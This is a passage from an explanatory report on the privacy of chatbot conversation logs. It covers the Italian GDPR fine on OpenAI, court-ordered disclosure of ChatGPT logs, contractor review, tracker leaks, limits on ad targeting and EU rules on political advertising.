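Under that ruling, OpenAI might be allowed to keep Denise's letter until she deletes it but have to stop using it for advertising long before then, though nobody yet knows how long. Rantos suggested that some data are more intrusive than others: browsing habits more than age or sex, passive behaviour such as visiting a page more than active behaviour such as clicking "like", and data from other websites more than data from the company's own. A message to a chatbot is active behaviour on the company's own service, so it would count as fairly unintrusive. That seems wrong for a draft that its writer meant nobody else to see. Rantos also wanted courts to consider what people reasonably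 expect, which would protect the draft better.

Italy took the strongest action against a chatbot provider, but its case failed. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, which could have included a title such as "Objection to asylum centre". The Italian regulator, the Garante, investigated and fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained its models on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not given users enough information, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also objected that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it and had no system for checking users' ages, and it ordered a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media.

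The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the lead regulator for a company that operates across the EU is usually the one in the country where the company has its European base. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante issued its decision, so the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland.

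The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the rules, and the Irish regulator can still take up the allegations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record on generative AI as one fine and "zero survivors". The Garante's case was about training on personal data in general, and no European regulator has yet tested a provider's settings against the rules on political opinions.

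### The *New York Times* and 20 million conversations

In the United States, a copyright case has done more than any privacy case to determine what happens to chat logs. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI models on its articles, and other publishers and authors have also sued. The plaintiffs wanted users' conversations as evidence of how ChatGPT uses their work.

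In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order led Altman to call for an "AI privilege". According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and many businesses that built their own products on OpenAI's models. Enterprise and education customers were exempt. When people deleted a conversation that summer, it disappeared from their accounts, but OpenAI kept a copy.

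OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company still held some data from April to September, which it said only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

Meanwhile, the publishers had asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. The publishers accepted but said they would keep asking for more, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI then tried to narrow its offer to conversations that contained search terms related to the publishers' work, but in November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) explains that Wang thought even conversations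 that didn't reproduce an article could matter to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He described users' chats as "voluntarily disclosed" to OpenAI and considered users' privacy interest in them weaker than that of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded. He also thought three safeguards were enough: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI stores, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and an existing court order restricted who could see the material.

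Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had asked or notified the users. It referred to 20 million people, but the sample is 20 million conversations, probably from fewer people. The complaint about consent is still fair. If the sample resembles WildChat, about 660,000 of the conversations are political, and about 54,000 contain a stated opinion. Removing names would protect someone who asked what a tariff is, but it would protect someone like Denise much less, because her messages could identify her without her name.

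The safeguards make it unlikely that a lawyer in New York would use the sample to find out how a laundry worker votes. A leak is the greater danger, and the amount of material that could leak has grown. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that OpenAI had only recently discovered these anonymous conversations and that the two sides still had to discuss how to protect users' privacy.

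*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accused it of deleting conversation logs. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. The accusation shows why a provider facing lawsuits may prefer to keep too much. It risks a penalty if it deletes logs that a court later asks for, whereas users rarely find out if it keeps logs longer than necessary. A deletion schedule fixed by law would give providers a better defence, though a court could still suspend it for a particular case.

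### Contractors who read chats

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to an investigation by the news site 404 Media, summarised in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors on the project, codenamed Project Lily, don't see usernames, but above the prompt they can see a summary of ChatGPT's memories about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

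That summary could reveal a user's politics even when the conversation doesn't. A contractor rating ChatGPT's recipe for leek and potato soup might read above it that the user is campaigning against an asylum centre on Mill Road. Excluding political conversations from review wouldn't prevent this unless OpenAI also removed political notes from the summary.

OpenAI first runs software called Privacy Filter over the conversations to remove personal information. The company says the software can make mistakes and miss uncommon identifiers. A tool that looks for names and addresses would also leave opinions in place.

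When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. OpenAI's page on consumer data mentions that outside service providers, as well as its own staff, may read chats. Constantin argues that this disclosure matters in Europe because of *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them. OpenAI can reply that it has told users, but a sentence on a help page probably isn't clear enough for a practice that lets strangers read their private drafts.

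Anthropic has human reviewers read chats from users who allow it, after removing account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed Meta contractors. The contractors said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

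### Governments, search engines and browser extensions

Governments ask for far fewer logs than the publishers did. OpenAI reports receiving 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosing data from 132 accounts. The number has presumably grown with the service, which had 700 million users by August 2025. Google's much larger totals cover all its services, so they don't show how many requests concerned Gemini. A low count is only partly reassuring, because a government asks about particular people and, unlike a contractor in Project Lily, can identify and arrest them.

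Users sometimes publish chats without meaning to. OpenAI let search engines list some ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a link, then removed the feature after public criticism. King and colleagues found that Amazon also let search engines list shared conversations, with the user's name removed.

Browser extensions can copy conversations without the provider's involvement. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users on Chrome, had been collecting people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots since July. The extension inserted a script into the chatbot's web page to copy each prompt and reply. It did this even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension. The publisher shared the data with an affiliated data broker for marketing analysis.

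The publisher had disclosed the collection in its privacy policy, but anyone who installed the extension before July received the new code through an automatic update. Providers' settings can't prevent this kind of copying because it happens on the user's own computer. Google deletes a temporary chat after 72 hours, but a data broker that obtained a copy could keep it for years.

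## Do the limits on advertising work?

Chatbot providers, unlike data brokers, can use conversations for marketing without having to copy them first. The providers that sell advertising have limited it for political chats. These limits probably work fairly well at keeping ads off the screen while someone is writing about politics. They do less to stop a political chat from influencing the ads that the user sees later, and very little to stop advertising based on interests that happen to correlate with support for a party. EU law bans advertising that relies on profiling with sensitive data, but the ban may not cover ChatGPT.

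### What the companies allow

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The advertisements appear in a labelled box below the chatbot's reply, and only people on the Free and Go plans see them. OpenAI does not show them to accounts that it thinks belong to under-18s.

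OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes how the company chooses which advertisements to show. Its software always considers the current conversation, the advertiser's text and targeting choices, and basic context such as the user's general location. If personalisation is on, the software can also use past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. Users can turn personalisation off, delete the stored advertising data, or accept fewer messages and features to avoid advertisements entirely.

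Personalised advertisements are "not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. OpenAI seems to be preparing to introduce them there. Its June privacy policy for Europe didn't mention them, but the current *EU privacy policy* lists them as a purpose for Free and Go users "to the extent it is available to you". The help page doesn't exempt the UK, so any advertisements OpenAI shows Denise might be personalised.

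Under its *Ad policies* (2026), last updated in November, OpenAI doesn't place advertisements on chats that involve political advocacy, persuasion or campaigning about elections, candidates or public policy, or on chats that focus on contentious social issues. It also rejects advertisements for or against politicians, parties and policies, and all advertisements from government bodies. Denise's letter tries to change a public decision about asylum, so no advertisement should appear beside it. A planning solicitor couldn't advertise to her anywhere on ChatGPT, because OpenAI accepts advertisements for legal services only in the United States.

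Meta can profit from what people tell its chatbot without putting advertisements in it. Under the plan that EPIC opposed, which took effect on 16 December 2025, someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking can expect more hiking advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, as The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads* explains. Meta says it leaves out conversations about political views, religion, health and sexual orientation. EMARKETER, a market research company, reports that the plan left out the EU, the UK and South Korea "for now" and doesn't use encrypted WhatsApp and Messenger chats. A conversation in one of Meta's apps can still affect advertisements in another if the user has linked the accounts.

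Microsoft has shown advertisements in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023, and its advertising network doesn't accept political ones. When Meta announced its plan, EMARKETER noted that Google hadn't gone as far with Gemini. Google's general advertising rules, set out in *Political content in personalized ads*, treat political opinions, parties and campaigns as a "sensitive interest category". Advertisers can't target such content at audiences they put together themselves, but they can use audiences Google has defined.

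### Beside the chat and after it

OpenAI's advertising policy restricts where an advertisement appears, but not which chats OpenAI can use to choose it. Suppose Denise lived in the United States and had personalisation and memory switched on. On Monday she writes her letter and sees no advertisement. On Thursday she asks for a soup recipe and sees an advertisement. OpenAI's software may use her past chats and memory to choose it, and neither the help page nor the advertising policy promises to exclude Monday's letter.

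Keeping political advertisers out doesn't solve this. A newspaper subscription is an ordinary digital product, and Denise is probably more likely than most people asking about soup to subscribe to a newspaper that campaigns against immigration. If ChatGPT had saved the memory note "Denise is campaigning against the asylum centre", the software could match her with that newspaper without showing a political advertisement or placing any advertisement beside a political chat.

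OpenAI's promise not to use sensitive data to infer characteristics about users might not prevent this, even if the promise covers politics. The software wouldn't need to infer anything from a note that already states what Denise is doing.

Meta makes the stronger promise about political chats, saying it won't use them for advertising at all. OpenAI gives users more control, because they can switch personalisation off, while Meta offers no way to opt out. The most protective policy would combine Meta's exclusion with OpenAI's switch, but no large provider that personalises advertisements seems to offer both.

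Mistakes are also easier to notice when an advertisement appears beside the sensitive chat than when it appears later. If OpenAI's filter failed on Monday, Denise would see an advertisement below her letter and could report it. But if a filter failed to stop the letter from influencing Thursday's advertisement, she would see it below a soup recipe, where it would look normal. OpenAI lets users ask why they are seeing a particular advertisement and view the topics used to personalise their advertisements, so she could look for "immigration" in the list. But the software can also use past chats and memory, so a harmless list wouldn't prove that her letter had no influence.

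OpenAI's two pages also describe the excluded chats differently. On the help page, the company says advertisements don't appear near "politics". The narrower advertising policy covers advocacy, persuasion, campaigning and mobilisation. Someone who asks how each party would change inheritance tax isn't campaigning. Most of the political messages in Zu's data were requests for information, so OpenAI's choice of definition could affect most political chats. Under the policy, a "passing reference" doesn't necessarily rule a chat out either. If Denise asked for a soup recipe for her union branch meeting, an advertisement could appear below the answer, chosen by software that had processed the mention of the union.

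OpenAI can also loosen these rules at any time. It published the policy in March 2026, and in April it stopped automatically blocking advertisements on chats about medical, legal and financial advice. It hasn't done the same for political chats, but it describes political advertisements as "currently" disallowed.

### Interests that go with a party

Interests such as hunting and churchgoing can indicate a person's politics even when a company excludes every political chat from ad targeting. My Privacy Blog's *The social media giant just monetized your chatbot interactions* reports that Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, raised this concern about Meta's exclusions.

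Simple arithmetic shows how strong a proxy can be. Suppose a country has equal numbers of Blue and Red voters, and 30% of Blues and 10% of Reds ask a chatbot about repairing old churches. An advertiser who reaches everyone who asks will have an audience that is 75% Blue. If the same shares ask about vintage tractors, and the two interests are independent within each party, 9% of Blues and 1% of Reds will have both interests, so an audience with both will be 90% Blue. That audience is only 5% of voters, but 5% is still a lot of people on a service with 1.2 billion weekly users.

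OpenAI doesn't show advertisements in chats about weapons, so a gun shop can't use questions about cleaning a rifle to reach Republicans. But OpenAI has no similar rule for chats about churches or tractors, so advertisers could still use those topics to reach them.

Advertisers can also supply their own data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced "custom audiences", which advertisers create by giving OpenAI data about their customers to match with ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) forbid advertisers from supplying data on political opinions or affiliation, religious beliefs or trade union membership, buying lists from data brokers, or using the tools to infer sensitive information. This rules out a party's membership list. But a shop could upload the email addresses of only the customers it believes to be conservative, and OpenAI couldn't tell from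 the file how the shop had chosen them.

Targeting can become political without anyone intending it. OpenAI now lets advertisers pay for results such as purchases, and its software learns which users to show an advertisement to. If conservatives buy more of a certain jacket, the software may learn to show the jacket to people who write like conservatives. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found something similar on Facebook in 2019. When they bought advertisements for Democratic and Republican politicians and aimed them at the same mixed audiences, Facebook's software delivered each one disproportionately to people likely to agree with it. A ban on political labels wouldn't stop this, because the software can do it without them.

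An advertiser can also learn something about people who click. OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as how many people saw an advertisement. But if a shop aims an advertisement at people who ask about church repairs and links it to a separate web page, the shop knows that visitors to that page probably asked about church repairs. When a visitor enters a name and address to place an order, the shop can connect that interest to the person. OpenAI's terms forbid using the results to infer sensitive information, but OpenAI couldn't easily see what a shop does on its own website.

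The harm from this is fairly limited while the advertisements are for products like jackets and soup bowls. Showing individual jobs or homes only to one party's supporters would be more serious, but OpenAI prohibits those advertisements. Proxies matter more on Meta's platforms, which have carried political advertisements in many countries. Meta's exclusion would stop a campaign from using a chat about immigration to target advertisements, but not necessarily a chat about tractors, which could be a proxy for political views.

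### Labels on X

Social media companies made similar promises years ago, but such promises don't always prevent political targeting. X's advertising rules barred targeting by political affiliation, but the European Commission was still able to use the names of parties and politicians to target ads in its "chat control" campaign. The European Data Protection Supervisor reprimanded the Commission for this in December 2024.

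In July 2025 EDRi, the research group AI Forensics and several other organisations complained about X under the DSA because advertisers were choosing or excluding people with labels that pointed to politics, religion or health. X could hardly argue that labels such as "communist" sorted people by ordinary interests. The case also shows how an advertising system can allow what a written policy forbids, since nobody at X had to approve the word "communist" before an advertiser used it.

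The complainants could see the labels because the DSA requires the largest platforms to publish a searchable record of advertisements, including how advertisers targeted them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over failings in its record, but the decision didn't deal with sensitive targeting.

In February 2024, EDRi and three other groups complained that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, which might reveal their politics. In response, LinkedIn switched the option off in Europe that June.

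Investigators may find less evidence for a complaint against a chatbot, even if the effect on users is the same. On X, an advertiser chose a word to target, and that choice stayed on record. A language model can match a newspaper's advertisement to a user's chats by comparing the texts, without anyone choosing or storing a label.

### What reaches outside firms

Company policies about advertisements inside a chatbot don't cover the trackers on the web page around it. Trackers are software from other firms that measures visits, finds faults or records which advertisement brought someone to the site. They often read the page's address and title. These reveal little on a shop's home page, but a chatbot page's title may show what the user is discussing, such as "Objection to asylum centre".

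The most detailed study, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. The team, mostly from IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, used the nine websites and eight Android apps in Spain in May 2026 and recorded where the data went. They varied whether the user accepted cookies, had a free or paid account, or shared the conversation.

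All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking firm. Six of the websites and three of the apps also sent outside firms conversation data, such as the link, title or text, often with an identifier for the user. According to Zahn in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, links were the most common leak, and on some services anyone with the link can read the whole chat. Grok, Gemini and Le Chat sent titles.

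MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026) goes through the results service by service. These four show how much they differ:

| Service | What outside firms received | What refusing cookies changed on the website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | Link and title, sent to Meta, TikTok, Google and X | Stopped it for the user's own chats |
| Claude | Chat identifier, sent to Datadog; link and email address, sent to Intercom | Stopped Datadog but not Intercom |
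| Perplexity | Link and email address, sent to Datadog | Nothing for Datadog |
| Le Chat | Link, title and email address, sent to Intercom | Users couldn't refuse |

Datadog monitors software performance and Intercom provides customer support, so neither is in the business of targeting advertisements. Grok's practice is more worrying because it involves Meta and TikTok, which are in that business. When someone opened a shared Grok conversation and accepted cookies, TikTok received a picture of part of the conversation.

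When users accepted cookies, Claude also passed information about their activity to 11 advertising platforms, including Facebook and TikTok. LeakyLM, an earlier report from the same institute, found that Anthropic had set this system to leave out chat titles. Anthropic sent the data from its own servers, so an ad blocker in the user's browser couldn't stop it, but refusing cookies did.

Refusing cookies often helps less than people expect. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that trackers at four of the nine services kept collecting data afterwards, and that paying for an account made no clear difference. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that 80.8% of outside services stayed active. That figure presumably counts any contact with an outside service, even if it reveals nothing about a conversation.

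Meta's promise about political chats covers conversations with its own chatbot. If a Grok user in Spain accepted cookies and wrote a letter like Denise's, Grok could send Meta the letter's title and a cookie that identifies the user's browser. Meta's terms prohibit websites from sending it sensitive information, but a tracker that copies every title will also copy the sensitive ones.

The study has limits. The researchers tested health questions, not political chats. That probably makes little difference, since a tracker that copies page titles does so whatever the subject. They also analysed each combination of settings only once, after trial runs had given consistent results, so they could have missed anything that a company shows to only some users. They counted Google's analytics as an outside service even on Gemini, where Google already has the chat. They found no evidence that any recipient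 had read the conversations.

Companies also keep changing their sites. In May, LeakyLM reported that ChatGPT sent the titles and links of free users' chats to Google Analytics whether or not they accepted cookies, and that Grok did the same. In the later paper, ChatGPT isn't among the services that sent titles, and refusing cookies stopped Grok's tracking. OpenAI added a notice about outside trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, though Cornelißen notes that nobody has shown the study prompted it.

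A US study suggests that the problem extends beyond a few careless companies. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026, accepting cookies each time. They found that 21 sent chat titles to trackers and nine sent the exact words of users' prompts. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked something from the conversation, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address. The test questions included one about the weather and one asking for a dentist, so ordinary chats leaked as well as sensitive ones. The researchers think the leaks are mostly inadvertent. The companies installed standard tracking software built for pages whose titles don't describe the visitor's private business.

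The simplest remedy is therefore for providers to give every chat page the same neutral title and show the descriptive one only in the user's list. They would also have to stop trackers from reading it there. Regulators could also act under existing law, because EU rules require consent before a website uses trackers that it doesn't need. The Madrid team reported its findings to data protection authorities in April 2026, and in May Spain's regulator asked for a discussion at EU level. No decision seems to have followed.

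### The EU's ban on sensitive profiling

Article 26(3) of the DSA bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, even with their consent. Where this ban doesn't apply, a company could ask a user in Dublin for explicit consent under the GDPR to choose advertisements based on her political chats.

The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and makes it available to the public at their request. Facebook and X clearly qualify. If Meta brought its plan to the EU, the ban would apply to advertisements on Facebook even if the user revealed her politics in a chat with Meta AI, because Article 26(3) concerns where the advertisement appears. Meta's exclusion of political chats would then be a legal duty, and Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA.

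ChatGPT is harder to classify. The European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the resulting duties begin in January 2027. Article 26 is in a part of the DSA that applies to online platforms, and the drafters mentioned search engines by name where they wanted to include them. On that reading, the ban doesn't apply to ChatGPT.

One argument for applying the ban is that a service can be both a search engine and an online platform. ChatGPT users can publish a conversation through a link, and Cornelißen reports that shared conversations on all nine services in the Madrid study opened without a login. Users can also build their own versions of ChatGPT for other people. OpenAI would reply that the DSA disregards public features that are minor and purely ancillary to a service, that hardly anyone opens ChatGPT to publish things, and that an advertisement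 below a private chat is unrelated to the public features. OpenAI probably has the better argument about the text, although it makes little sense for a political post on Facebook to get more protection from advertisers than a private draft in ChatGPT.

The search engine duties could still help. OpenAI will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to privacy and elections and take reasonable steps to reduce them, which can include changing its advertising system. It will also have to publish a record of its advertisements, similar to the record that exposed the labels on X. This must show the main criteria used to target each advertisement, including any groups the advertiser excluded. But it might not show that one user saw an advertisement because of a memory note about an asylum centre.

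Even if the ban applies, it covers only advertisements based on profiling. Personalised advertising that uses months of chats to predict someone's interests is clearly profiling. It is less clear whether contextual advertising counts as profiling. The traditional example is a newspaper that prints an advertisement for tents beside an article about camping. Everyone who reads the article sees the advertisement, so the newspaper hasn't evaluated anyone. OpenAI could argue that it does the same when it puts an advertisement for saucepans below a soup recipe.

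But a chat is very different from an article, because the user wrote half of it and may have described herself in it. If someone tells ChatGPT that she works nights in a hospital laundry and that her feet hurt, an advertisement for cushioned shoes depends on facts about her. OpenAI also says its software considers the "intent" of the conversation and selects advertisements by "expected relevance and outcomes", whether or not the user allows personalisation. Predicting whether this user will click comes close to profiling as the GDPR defines it.

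A sensible rule may be to let advertising software use the subject of a request but not what the user reveals about herself. A court might find that rule hard to apply to a language model, which processes both together. OpenAI could make it easier by giving the advertising system only a short description of the product the user seems to want, such as "saucepans".

The GDPR's rules on special category data apply whatever a court decides about the DSA. They are Denise's main protection in the UK, which has no equivalent of the DSA's Article 26(3).

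### American laws and proposals

Many US state privacy laws let people opt out of "targeted advertising", but they usually define it narrowly. In Virginia's law, which several other states have followed, the term covers advertisements based on what someone does over time across unrelated companies' websites, but not those a company chooses from activity on its own site or from the user's current search or visit. The opt-out therefore doesn't stop OpenAI from using a person's chats to choose advertisements in ChatGPT, whether the chats are from today or last year. It is more useful against the OpenAI Pixel, a tracker that advertisers install on their own websites to show which sales came from ChatGPT.

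Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots has the clearest rule on using chats for advertising. A company can't use what someone types to decide whether to show them an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. The company may still advertise the chatbot itself. The rule covers both contextual and personalised advertising.

Two proposals from 2026, the model bill by Winters and colleagues and New Jersey's A5607, would extend this approach to general chatbots, but neither is law. A full ban is easy to understand, but it would remove much of the value of advertising on a free chatbot. OpenAI says advertising helps it offer ChatGPT free or cheaply to more people, and it might respond to a ban with tighter limits for people who don't pay.

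A narrower rule would allow advertisements based on the current chat but not on past chats or memory. OpenAI already works this way in the EEA, so the rule is practical. Outsiders could also test compliance with paired accounts. If accounts with different chat histories consistently saw different advertisements, that would suggest a breach. A ban that covered only political chats would be harder to test, because a provider could attribute any difference to the other chats.

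## Do election rules keep logs out of campaigns?

Advertising rules mostly bind the companies that hold logs, but election rules can also bind the parties that want to use them. The EU has the strictest election rules. A campaign there can't lawfully target online ads at people based on political views found in their chats, even with their consent. The UK lets registered parties hold data about voters' opinions without consent, and American campaigns routinely buy such data. Brazil requires consent and has banned chatbots from recommending candidates.

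### What Cambridge Analytica did

Much of this law is a response to Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that used Facebook data in American campaigns. The UK regulator seized many of the firm's computers and described what it found in a final letter to Parliament (ICO 2020).

The data came from a personality quiz app that Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic, ran on Facebook. Only about 300,000 people used the app, but it also collected data about their friends, so the total reached as many as 87 million people. Kogan's company supplied Cambridge Analytica with data on roughly 30 million of them, all registered US voters. Almost none of these voters had used the app. Denise's union colleagues would be in the same position if a campaign obtained her log.

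Cambridge Analytica used names, dates of birth and locations to match the 30 million with voter files and consumer data it already held. The combined records included scores for how often someone voted, whether they were likely to be a Republican or a Democrat, and their personality. Other models predicted partisanship, some using likes for topics such as "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association". The firm then grouped similar people so that campaigns could advertise to them.

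The ICO found that the firm mostly used free, standard software, and that its claim to hold 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans looked exaggerated. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models, and some of its own staff doubted them.

The ICO also could not establish which of Kogan's data, if any, went into a particular part of a campaign. It ruled out their use in the Brexit referendum because the data were about American voters. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that the letter was too narrow and ignored newer evidence that the Trump campaign had tried to deter Black Americans from voting, but that evidence was about what the campaign attempted. The information commissioner wrote in 2018 that "we may never know" whether anyone had unknowingly changed their vote, according to the Society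 for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018). The scandal is good evidence that a company can misuse political data on a huge scale, but it does little to show that this wins elections.

Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, the most the old law allowed. Cambridge Analytica's parent company received an £18,000 fine, and its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running companies for seven years.

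None of this reliably got the data back. In April 2017 Nix certified to Facebook that the firm had permanently deleted everything. The ICO found that employees were still deleting copies from linked databases and backups around that time, and were confused about how well the deletion had worked. Other copies were in people's Gmail accounts. A campaign that obtained chat logs could lose track of them just as easily, and rules on how it may use them wouldn't help much after that.

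### The EU's four tests

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers advertising by or for parties and candidates, unless the message is purely private or commercial. It also covers anyone else's advertising if it is likely and designed to influence an election, voting behaviour or lawmaking.

Anyone who uses personal data to decide who sees a political advertisement online has to pass four tests:

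1. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, collected them from the person concerned.
2. The person gave explicit consent to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The targeting doesn't involve profiling with special category data.
4. The targeting doesn't use the data of anyone whom the controller knows, with reasonable certainty, to be at least a year under voting age.

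Suppose Denise lives in Ireland, and a party there wants to advertise to ChatGPT users who are worried about migration. OpenAI doesn't accept political advertisements, so suppose also that it has dropped that policy.

The party can fairly argue that it passes the first test if OpenAI selects the audience from its own logs, since OpenAI collected the chats from its users. But a strict regulator might object, because the regulation's preamble expects advertisers and platforms to count as joint controllers in most cases, and the party collected nothing from Denise. The party would clearly fail the test if it bought a list of worried users from a data broker, or if OpenAI used Denise's chats to target a colleague she had mentioned.

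For the second test, OpenAI would have to ask Denise a separate question about political advertising. A general choice to allow personalised advertisements wouldn't count. If she had already refused through an automatic signal, such as a browser setting, OpenAI normally couldn't ask her again. It would also have to offer an equivalent service without political advertisements to people who refused. The regulation requires consent even for data that people have made public, so OpenAI would still need hers although the council had published her letter.

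The plan fails the third test because selecting people who are worried about migration sorts them by political opinion. Under the GDPR alone, explicit consent could make this lawful, but the preamble to the political advertising regulation rules out using any of the exceptions in the GDPR's Article 9 for online political advertising. It also extends the ban to opinions inferred from ordinary data, whether or not the inference is true and whatever the category is called, so renaming the audience "interested in housing" would not avoid the ban. A preamble guides courts without binding them, but Poland's data protection authority (UODO) takes the same view of inferred data in *New regulations on transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2025).

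This avoids much of the dispute about when a log becomes political data. Denise's question about flooding on Mill Road may or may not be special category data while it is stored, but the ban applies once a campaign uses it to work out which side she is on.

The fourth test is easier to meet. OpenAI holds users' dates of birth, and Ireland's voting age is 18, so the company would have to leave out anyone it knew to be under 17. It wouldn't have to collect more data to identify users who had lied about their age.

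Other versions of the plan would do better or worse, assuming that everyone had consented:

| Whom the party tries to reach | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| All adult users in Cork | Allowed |
| Users whose past chats suggest worry about migration | Banned |
| Users who ask about church repairs, chosen because such people tend to vote for the party | Probably banned |
| Anyone asking about migration at that moment | Unclear |
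| Whoever the advertising software thinks will click | Depends on what the software has learned |

Targeting the church audience is probably unlawful because the party is using an interest as a stand-in for a political opinion. A party that wanted to tell the same people about grants for old buildings would have a better case. Targeting someone who is asking about migration right now is difficult to judge because it is unsettled whether reading a single conversation counts as profiling. This is just as unsettled for commercial advertisements.

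The last row may matter most in practice. The regulation covers software that chooses viewers to increase an advertisement's reach, even if the party asked for no particular audience. If the software learned to favour people who write like opponents of migration, it would arguably be profiling them by their politics, but a regulator would find this hard to prove. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), however, each targeted advertisement must come with information about which groups it was aimed at, why, and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver it.

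### What the EU rules leave out

If Denise asks ChatGPT which party to vote for, its answer may draw on a memory note about her campaign. That answer could be the most closely tailored political message she ever receives, but nobody has paid for it. It probably isn't political advertising unless OpenAI or someone acting for a party designed it to influence her vote.

However, the targeting tests can apply even when nobody has paid for a message, because they also cover messages that an organisation produces and distributes itself. A party would therefore probably have to pass them if it ran its own chatbot and tailored the replies to what each user had said. An AI company might also have to pass them if it tuned its chatbot's answers to turn particular users against a bill on AI.

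Parties can write to their members, former members and newsletter subscribers without passing the tests if they use only the details that people gave when they signed up, and don't use personal data to choose which of them to contact or to vary the message. A party that read its members' conversations with its own chatbot to decide who should get an email about migration would lose this exemption.

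The tests also apply only online. If the Irish party bought scores derived from chats and used them to decide which doors to knock on, only the GDPR would apply. The GDPR covered the Austrian postal service's party scores, but it allows such processing with explicit consent.

The regulation restricts how data is used, which is the approach Solove and CIPL prefer. It doesn't limit how long OpenAI keeps Denise's letter, and it is as hard for outsiders to check as other restrictions on use. But it is stricter than most of them, because its main ban applies even when people consent.

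Data protection authorities enforce the four tests and can impose fines as large as those under the GDPR. They started with little guidance. The European Commission's *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) appeared two days before the rules took full effect, and Poland had not yet passed the national law needed to implement them fully. The EDPB (2026) consulted interested groups in March about separate guidelines on targeting, and in its June report on the meeting it still called them "future guidelines". Campaigners had already used the GDPR against political microtargeting. According to a timeline by the trade publication PPC Land, noyb filed complaints against German parties in March 2023.

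### Google and Meta leave the market

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop running political advertisements in the EU before the new rules applied. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would do the same that October. According to the European news site Pulse-Z, both blamed legal uncertainty. Google added that no reliable database listed all the votes held in the EU's 27 countries, and Meta called the requirements unworkable.

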